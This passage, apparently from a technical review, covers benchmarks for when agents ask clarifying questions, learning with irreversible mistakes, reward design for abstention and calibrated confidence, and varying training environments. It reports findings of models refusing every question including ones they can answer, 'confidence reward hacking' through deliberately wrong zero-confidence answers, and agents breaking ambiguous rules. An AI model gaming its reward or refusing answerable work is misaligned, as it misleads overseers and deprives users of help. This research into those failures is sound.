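As with the F-score used for SimpleQA, asking another question raises the expected score if its chance of hitting a gap is above $F/2$, so the threshold for asking is lowest for the agents that are worst at it. The threshold also doesn't account for how much damage a wrong guess would do.

The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts, first with all the details supplied and then when it had to ask for them.

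| Model | Database tasks | Ask-F1 | Programming tasks | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% → 5% | 22% | 67% → 2% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% → 17% | 32% | 67% → 1% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% → 35% | 45% | 85% → 5% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% → 39% | 58% | 69% → 9% | 30% |

The drop is so steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If it has an independent 60% chance of resolving each of the four gaps, it resolves them all in only 13% of attempts. The share of gaps resolved measures asking more directly, but it was also low, with no model resolving more than 37% in the programming tasks.

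Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, using a different scoring rule for questions. Each question that targeted a gap earned 0.3 and each irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1, so a question had a positive expected score if it had more than a 25% chance of being useful. The model also received a reward at the end based on the share of gaps it found. It got better at asking questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks.

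*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes details from existing office, programming and tool-use tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, and adds a simulated user who can supply the missing details. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the originals, 47% of the incomplete versions without the user and 78% with the user. On the incomplete programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked the user questions in 81% of runs, and the share it solved rose from 69% without the user to 91% with the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and solved 79% with or without the user.

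Questions don't lower the score in LHAW, but one experiment varied the prompt's description of how busy the user was. Over 300 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user sitting beside it, waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. It completed 64.9% of the intermediate goals with the waiting user and 56.0% with the executive.

Pu and colleagues' results suggest how much each question helped, though they don't quantify the harm of an interruption. The 142 extra questions raised completion by 8.9 percentage points over 300 runs, equivalent to about 27 whole tasks, or 0.19 of a task per question. They were therefore worth asking only if each interruption did less harm than losing about a fifth of a task. The 124 questions to the executive added about 0.40 of a task each, so the model was fairly good at keeping the more valuable questions when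 it asked fewer.

An agent could ask about most vague instructions simply by asking about everything, so its rate of asking is not enough to judge it by. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask, therefore also reports how often its agent correctly judged whether to ask. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in the accuracy of this judgment.

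The newest of these benchmarks, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives no replies. It has seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, one of the goal, the context or the rules is either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, were tested in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. The table shows the complete version and four of the six incomplete ones.

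| What is wrong with the instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent can hardly obey a rule it was never told, so the zero in the last row is not in itself evidence of carelessness. Ambiguous rules are a fairer test because the instruction gives the agent some reason to ask. The agent still broke the rules in more than half of those runs.

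Agents rarely asked for help on the incomplete versions. They did so in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. The harness affected the rate more than the model did, so a low rate may reflect the software around a model as much as the model itself.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average on the complete task. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing. Since agents succeeded on about 77% of complete tasks, the 3.2% figure suggests that they asked questions in only about 4% of the runs with missing rules. It is hard to proceed without a goal, but an agent can finish the job without noticing that a rule is missing.

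AM-Bench also gives an agent no reason to ask more often. An agent that waits for a reply leaves its task unfinished, and AM-Bench scores that as a failure even if waiting was right.

### When a mistake is permanent

These tests can restart after a failed run, so an agent can learn from its mistakes over many attempts. Plaut uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why this way of learning fails when mistakes are permanent. An agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a state that gives 1 point on every later step, the other leads to a state that gives none, and the agent can't leave either state. Better exploration doesn't help, because the agent can find out which action is which only by trying one, and it can't undo that choice.

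Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that most theoretical guarantees for learning agents avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error or gets a periodic reset. Others avoid it by measuring regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, only in the states the agent reaches. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, since nothing it could do there would earn more. Plaut and colleagues instead run the agent and the reference policy separately from the same start and compare their total rewards. On this measure, an agent that chooses Hell has a regret of $T-1$ after $T$ steps.

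An agent can be allowed to ask for help. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), Xie, Tajwar and colleagues trained agents to detect and avoid states they couldn't leave unaided, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table, and to call for assistance if they entered one. This works if a person can put the object back. If nobody can repair the mistake, the agent has to ask before making it, and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that the agent therefore needs a way to decide when to ask.

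In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent can ask a mentor at any step, and the mentor shows what it would do in the current state. The agent decides as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent searches its stored examples for the most similar state in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If even that state is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks, copies the mentor and stores the new example. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

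It also asks at random from time to time, to keep improving the learning algorithm. If $n$ numbers describe each state, the theorem says that over $T$ steps both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The exponent is less than 1, so the average regret and the share of steps with a question both shrink toward zero as $T$ grows. The agent comes to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

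The central assumption is that what the agent learns in one state is nearly right in similar ones. Write $\pi(s)$ for the mentor's action in state $s$ and $P(s,a)$ for the probabilities of what happens after action $a$. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption local generalization:

$$\lVert P(s,\pi(s)) - P(s,\pi(s'))\rVert \le L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert.$$

In words, if the agent uses the mentor's action from another state $s'$, the consequences differ from those of the right action by at most a fixed multiple $L$ of the distance between the two states. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state, can measure these distances exactly, and knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to have finite VC or Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of complexity. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the theorem guarantees only that the agent will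 do nearly as well as the mentor.

The proof bounds the agent's total extra risk of disaster over all $T$ steps, compared with the mentor's, because a small average risk per step can add up. An agent with a 0.1% chance of disaster at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The total extra risk shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. A disaster can lose the agent at most one point per step, or $T$ points in all, so multiplying the extra risk by $T$ gives the exponent in the theorem.

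The guarantee becomes very weak when states are complicated. Over a million steps, the formula gives questions on about 3% of steps when $n = 1$ and 53% when $n = 10$. Reducing the 53% to 1% would take $10^{44}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the need for questions.

Measuring similarity is just as difficult. In CoinRun, two screens that differ only in the position of the coin have almost identical pixels but can require different moves. An agent that measured similarity by pixels would treat the unfamiliar screen as familiar. The theorem shows that asking for help in unfamiliar states is enough if the agent can recognize them, but the CoinRun methods were poor at recognizing them.

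An agent may also have no mentor to ask. Plaut reports work with Sarah Liaw on an agent that can either act or use a safe fallback that always earns 0. Acting can earn a positive or an extremely negative reward, and an agent that chooses the fallback doesn't learn what acting would have earned. Their algorithm always uses the fallback in states beyond a set distance from the agent's training, and this distance is larger for longer runs. Within it, the agent acts except in regions where acting has clearly turned out badly. Its average reward approaches that of the best policy, provided that rewards change gradually across states and the states are independent random draws.

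This kind of caution depends on rewards falling gradually with distance from the training states. Mistakes in nearby states are then small, but a sudden drop in reward could make even a nearby state disastrous. Plaut suggests studying "close calls", such as a car passing within inches of another, as another way to learn about danger. A game that scores only collisions would record a close call as an ordinary success.

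## Training models to abstain and to state their confidence

A scoring rule changes a model's behavior only through a training algorithm, which can distort the rule's effect. Even if a rule would lead an ideal test-taker to abstain at the right moments, a real model trained with that rule can learn to abstain always or never.

### From a score to a habit

Much recent work on abstention uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same question. It turns each response's reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

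$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

It then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so it reinforces only responses that score above the group's average.

Suppose the model writes a group of eight responses. A right-or-wrong reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. The table shows how far the rewards for errors and abstentions are from the group's average reward, before dividing by the standard deviation.

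| Eight responses | Right-or-wrong: error | Right-or-wrong: abstention | Three-way: error | Three-way: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstain | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| 4 right, 2 wrong, 2 abstain | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstain | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| 8 abstain | – | 0 | – | 0 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, an abstention earns the same lowest reward as an error, so its advantage is never positive, and training makes abstention less likely whenever the group contains a right answer. With the three-way reward, abstention becomes more likely when errors outnumber right answers and less likely when right answers outnumber them. This matches the correctness threshold of one half for an error penalty of $L = 1$.

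### Three-way rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on CRAG, a set of factual questions, using both kinds of reward. The right-or-wrong reward quickly drove abstention almost to zero. The table gives the CRAG results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents, as percentages of all questions.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
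|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

Training with the three-way reward instead of the right-or-wrong reward led to about 20 fewer wrong answers and about 4 fewer right answers per hundred questions. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

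Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an error earns −1 and abstaining earns $a$. Answering is then better than abstaining when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore set thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, and the model abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions. A reward of 0 gave the best test score, but that score was right answers minus errors, which is what a reward of 0 trains the model to maximize. A test with a heavier penalty for errors could have favored a higher reward for abstaining.

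*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) varies the error penalty $L$ instead, and suggests $L = 1$ for homework help and $L = 100$ for medical diagnosis. Other methods set the reward separately for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents this way. It rewards a refusal with one minus the model's estimated accuracy on that question before training, and subtracts a penalty when the model's overall behavior starts to collapse.

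Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, estimate a question's difficulty from the group of responses sampled for it. If a share $\hat p$ of the attempted answers is right, they add $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention. In a group with 2 right answers and 4 wrong ones, $\hat p$ is one third and the bonus is also one third. They add the bonus to the advantage because adding it to the reward would raise the group's average on hard questions and so weaken the reinforcement of rare right answers. In a single training run, their method beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of the 31 parts of AbstentionBench, which is hardly better than chance.

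### Refusing everything, or never refusing

A group of responses gives the model no training signal about when to abstain if all of them abstain or none do. If all eight abstain, every reward and every advantage is 0, and there is no answer to reinforce. If none abstain, there is no abstention to reinforce, however large the reward for it. The size of the error penalty $L$ then has no effect either, because in a group containing only right and wrong answers, raising $L$ widens the gap between the two rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the increase.

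In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and tried four rewards for "I don't know". Each cell in the table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
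|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen 68%. A model that cannot tell which of its answers are wrong does best by answering every question if its accuracy is above the threshold and none if it is below. Granite's abstention rate jumps from 7% to 78% as the threshold passes its accuracy. Qwen, whose accuracy is above all four thresholds, keeps answering most questions. Granite did retain some ability to tell which answers were right at a reward of 0, since about 70% of the answers it still gave were correct. The test had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

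On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" in 0.03% of its responses before training. At that rate, a group of eight responses contains an abstention for about one question in 400. After reinforcement learning, the model never abstained, and got 66% right and 34% wrong. In another run, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a slightly lower reward for abstaining, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They describe this result favorably by comparing it with the untrained model, which got about half the problems wrong. But compared with the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, it gave 31 fewer right answers and only 8 fewer wrong ones per hundred problems.

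Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model can slide into refusing even the questions it knows. Let $\sigma(v)$ be the probability that the model attempts an answer, where $v$ is an internal number that training adjusts and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If an attempt is right with probability $q$, its expected score is $m = q - L(1-q)$. Developers usually add a second term, of strength $\beta$, that pulls the model back toward its starting value $v_0$. In the simplest case, the combined push on $v$ is

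$$\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big].$$

The factor in front multiplies both the reward for good answers and the pull toward the original model. It shrinks toward zero as the model stops answering, so the pull weakens when it is needed as a safeguard.

If each question had its own $v$, the model would learn to answer the questions it knows and decline the rest. In practice, questions share the model's parameters, so training it to answer fewer hard questions also makes it less likely to answer easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that, under further technical conditions, the model collapses into declining every question when answering everything would lose points on average. During the collapse, the average reward rises toward zero because the model makes fewer errors, so a developer watching only the reward would see steady improvement.

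They tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer those questions, it still got 94% to 97% right. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in a control run, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps.

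Dividing by the standard deviation adds another distortion. Suppose seven of the eight responses abstain and one answers. The lone answer's advantage is $+\sqrt{7}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{7}$ if it is wrong, whatever the value of $L$. The update is therefore the same as if $L$ were 1. With a stated penalty of 9, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of −3, but training makes the model more likely to give that answer.

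Collapse is not inevitable. TruthRL uses $L = 1$, which this distortion leaves unchanged, and answering everything may not be a losing policy on its training questions. Llama started with slightly more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG with retrieved documents. Che and colleagues deliberately built a mixture in which answering everything is a losing policy, and they tested only one family of models. Before training with a three-way reward, a developer can check which case applies by comparing the model's accuracy on the training questions with the threshold $t$.

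### Rewarding an honest number

A model can instead answer every question and state a confidence $c$, which the algorithm scores. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call this RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With $o = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = o - (c - o)^2,$$

a point for being right minus the Brier score. A confident right answer earns 1, a confident error −1, and an error at zero confidence 0.

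Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. The best confidence to state is $p$, and the expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model always does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An absurd answer given with zero confidence would get a perfect Brier score, but its expected reward would be zero.

If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward becomes $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence then does better, because it earns 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer is better whenever $p$ is below about 65%. The table shows Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy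 after training with different rewards, on questions from which the researchers had removed some of the source passages.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers and Brier, equal weight | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and Brier, Brier doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
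| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The doubled Brier term did proportionally more damage on harder questions, as the formula predicts. Some trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But a bad incentive doesn't always have this effect. The doubled term drove accuracy to zero on one set of mathematics problems and barely changed it on another.

With the equal weighting, RLCR works well on familiar questions. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Rewarding only correctness gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an expected calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% and 0.03. On mathematics, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the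 reward, since prompting the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Che and colleagues propose a similar reward to fix collapse. The model must always answer and report a confidence, so the learning signal does not disappear. The developer applies the confidence threshold only at deployment. The reward gives correct answers twice the weight of the Brier term. With equal weights, the expected reward would follow $p^2$, whose slope is zero at $p = 0$, so the model would have little reason to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong. Equal weighting did not cause this problem in most of Tan and colleagues' tests, so the extra weight may matter mainly for very hard questions.

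In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the repaired training raised the share of questions answered from 47% to around 80%, and accuracy rose as well. The confidence came from a small added readout of the model's internal state, so the result doesn't show that a model would learn to write equally good confidence values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that on programming problems, written confidences cluster around a few values for right and wrong answers alike, even after RLCR. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that supervised training on confidence beforehand spreads them out.

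### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer can also use a separate program to withhold a model's doubtful answers instead of training the model to abstain. Two papers from October 2026 compare the two approaches, and both favor the separate program, though for different reasons.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, train a model on accuracy alone and then filter its answers with a probe of its internal activations. They compare this method with R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong, and UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method with changing rewards. In each comparison, they set the filter to answer the same share of questions as the model trained to abstain, so that neither could gain just by answering less. The table gives the error rates among the answers given,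 averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions.

| Trained abstention method | Its error rate | Original model, filtered | Accuracy-trained model, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TruthRL beat the filtered original model mostly because reinforcement learning had improved its answers, which accuracy training also does. When Zhang and colleagues filtered the original model with its strongest confidence measure, about 84% of the withheld answers were wrong, the same figure as for TruthRL's abstentions. The accuracy-trained model, when filtered, beat TruthRL by a small margin, and almost all of that margin came from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B.

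In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared prompting, reinforcement learning and filtering on Qwen3-14B. For a threshold $t$, a right answer earned $1-t$, a wrong answer lost $t$ and an abstention earned 0. The results are averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. "Errors" below means the share of answers given that were wrong.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Errors | Score | NQ-Open: score |
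|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning variants | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Original model, calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Original model, trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning did far better than prompting but hardly better than always abstaining. The trained selector, a copy of the model fine-tuned to judge whether an answer is right, did best. Its three training runs took about 2 hours, compared with almost 24 hours for the 12 reinforcement-learning runs. On NQ-Open, a question set the selector had not trained on, every method scored below a system that always abstains.

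The papers conflict on whether reinforcement learning beats a filter on the original model, and the amount of training may explain why. Terven and colleagues used only 504 questions for reinforcement learning, and their results varied so much between runs that they could not tell which variants helped. If TruthRL's advantage lies in better answers, 504 questions may have been too few to produce it.

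Results conflict on how well the abstention reward controls how often a model abstains. Jha and colleagues moved Granite from no abstention to total abstention by changing one reward. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the share of questions answered varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings, and sometimes in the wrong direction. GRPO's normalization could be part of the reason, because a lone answer among seven abstentions gets an advantage of $\pm\sqrt{7}$ whichever of those rewards is used. But Jha and colleagues also used GRPO with groups of eight, so the difference probably depends on the models and questions as well. A filter avoids this uncertainty because its threshold can be changed without retraining.

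Filters can make a system abstain well even if its training rewarded only right answers, provided that its internal signals still separate good answers from bad. However, the model itself has learned to guess and will do so wherever it is used without the filter.

### Practice on forecasts

Forecasting questions suit this kind of training because even a very capable model cannot be certain of most outcomes. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models with several proper scores as rewards and tested them on 965 new questions. Every trained model had a lower Brier score and calibration error than the original model. Training on the Brier score gave the lowest Brier score, and training on the logarithmic score gave the lowest calibration error.

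GRPO's normalization causes problems here too. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half the responses in a group forecast 68% and half 72%. If the event happens, the higher forecast's Brier score is better by 0.024. If it doesn't, the lower forecast's is better by 0.056. Since $0.7 \times 0.024 = 0.3 \times 0.056$, the two effects cancel on average and the model stays near 70%. Dividing the rewards by the group's standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The higher forecast then scores better 70% of the time and worse 30% of the time, by the same margin, so training pushes the forecast up toward certainty.

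*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) identified this bias and found that removing the division restores calibration. *AlphaBet* (2026) also drops the division when training forecasting agents. It shows that with more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can instead flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

Small models have gained a lot from such practice. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained an open model with 3 billion active parameters on about 2,100 questions, with a search tool. The model beat larger commercial models, including versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro, at about 5% of their cost. Its lead was widest on 104 questions with market prices between 30% and 70%, which had no obvious answer to copy. Its calibration error fell by 30% to 40%, even in a version without search or market prices.

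*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends testing on questions that were still open during training, because a model may already have read about the past events it trains on. News is a convenient but biased source of questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which used news reports to train an 8-billion-parameter model, notes that some events, such as scientific breakthroughs, are easier to "predict" because the press covers them late.

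### Care or a local habit

A model that has learned to judge how likely each answer is to be correct should still give useful confidence estimates on unfamiliar tasks, but one that has learned only how often it is right on the training questions should give wrong estimates wherever its accuracy differs.

Some abstention training transfers poorly to other tasks. Wei and colleagues tested their CRAG-trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model solved 83% of the problems and got 16% wrong. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it declined 91% and solved 2%. TruthRL transferred much better, and the model trained with it declined 3%, solved 85% and got 13% wrong.

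Calibration learned on one question set transfers partly to others. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA to state its confidence, then tested it on six other question sets. Its average calibration error on those sets was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the original model and 0.46 for a model trained only for correctness, but this was still seven times its error of 0.03 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar sets, the model also gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

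On the six unfamiliar datasets, the RLCR model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 54% for the original model and 50% for chance. This improvement shows that it had learned to do more than lower its confidence on every answer, which alone can reduce an overconfident model's calibration error.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) used proper scoring rules to train models to judge scientific evidence. It found that calibration carried over to other scientific fields, but the ability to separate true from false did not. The original models were underconfident, and training moved their average forecast close to the true rate of 50%, an average that can transfer to a new field without any understanding of it.

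In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA. Its calibration error matched that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its accuracy was far lower. They see calibration as a general skill, separate from knowledge. That may be right, but a model that gets most SimpleQA questions wrong can also achieve a low calibration error by giving every answer low confidence. *CALIBER* (2026), which also trains on mathematics, reports better calibration on science questions and TriviaQA but treats SimpleQA separately, as a more extreme shift.

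Separate confidence programs have the same difficulty. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) applied standard corrections, fitted on questions from other sources, to forecasts on 3,208 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and calibration got worse. The paper's own correction, trained to model the spread of uncertainty, held up. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a companion model to judge another model's answers. The companion stayed accurate as the other model was trained further, but became less reliable when that training was RLCR, probably because RLCR had changed the internal representations the companion relied on.

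All these tests move a model from one set of questions to another, but an agent's confidence has to cover a long series of actions, some of which change what happens next. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) observes that earlier calibration training, including RLCR, targets single answers, not an agent's eventual success on a long task.

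## Varying environments during training

The 2017 lava agents trained on a single map and failed when the bridge moved by one cell. The obvious remedy is to train on many maps. A designer can randomize a simulator's settings, have a program generate the levels, or train another system to pick environments the agent still handles badly.

### Random settings and generated levels

In domain randomization, the designer chooses a range for each uncertain simulator setting, and the simulator draws new values from these ranges for every training episode. The agent learns whatever works best on average. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that will pick objects out of a warehouse bin. Its developer may not know how the objects will lie, but can have the simulator scatter them differently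 in each episode.

Procedural generation uses a program to build whole levels from random numbers. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues created CoinRun, an environment that works this way, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They trained agents on anything from 100 levels to an unlimited supply, then tested them on unseen levels. The table shows the share of levels solved by agents with the stronger of two networks.

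| Training levels | Solved in training | Solved when new |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

An agent trained on 100 levels solved almost all of them but failed a third of new levels. In other games, agents needed more training levels to generalize. In a maze game, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the difference disappeared only with about 128,000 training mazes.

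The Procgen suite extended the test to 16 games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the training levels. In another experiment, agents always played the same levels in the same order, much as in an Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

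An agent's average success rate doesn't show how it fails. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, a 2019 study from Oxford, agents crossed small grids with one lava cell. They earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for touching the lava, and got 0 if they ran out of time, so an agent on an unfamiliar map could fail harmlessly by wandering about. The study reports that agents with perfect results in training often walked into the lava on new maps instead, and some still did so after training on 1,000 maps.

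Averaging nine independently trained networks made the grid agents safer, as did adding a classifier that blocked moves it predicted would be catastrophic. In CoinRun, averaging five agents hardly helped. OATML, the Oxford group behind the study, suspects that combining the agents' choices at every step made their movements incoherent, which is dangerous in a game where a jump takes about five steps to land. The agents' disagreement still helped predict a fall into lava one step ahead when they had trained on 10 levels, but it helped less over longer periods or with more training levels.

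These studies drew the test levels from the same generator as the training levels, so they measured how well agents handle new levels that vary in the same ways. The agents that ran past the moved coin had also trained on generated levels. Their generator varied the obstacles but always put the coin at the right-hand end, so more levels of that kind would not have taught them that the coin mattered.

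### How rare the important levels can be

A designer who varies the coin's position still has to do it often enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" earns almost the same reward as "go to the cheese". The researchers call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the wrong goal can do badly there.

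Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing, meaning that the cheese is not in the corner. A mouse that always runs to the corner then has an average score at most $\alpha$ below the best possible, so if the share is 1%, it loses at most 0.01. If training stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can end with a mouse that always runs to the corner.

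In the experiments, domain randomization produced agents with the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two games and about 1% in a third. An earlier study by Langosco, Koch and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels was enough.

### Choosing environments by regret

Randomly generated environments also rarely have structure. Blocks placed at random on a grid almost never form the walls of a maze, so an agent trained on them gets little practice at mazes. A designer could instead train a second network to make environments as hard as possible for the agent, but that network can succeed by building unsolvable mazes.

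Dennis and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing environments for their regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. For an agent with policy $\pi$ in an environment with settings $\theta$, where $U^\theta$ is the return, this is

$$\text{Regret}^\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} U^\theta(\pi') - U^\theta(\pi).$$

The best achievable return is usually unknown. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. The agent that the developer wants to train is the protagonist, and the estimate is

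$$\text{Regret}^\theta(\pi^P, \pi^A) = U^\theta(\pi^A) - U^\theta(\pi^P).$$

Training repeats four steps:

1. A designer network places the start, the goal and the obstacles.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
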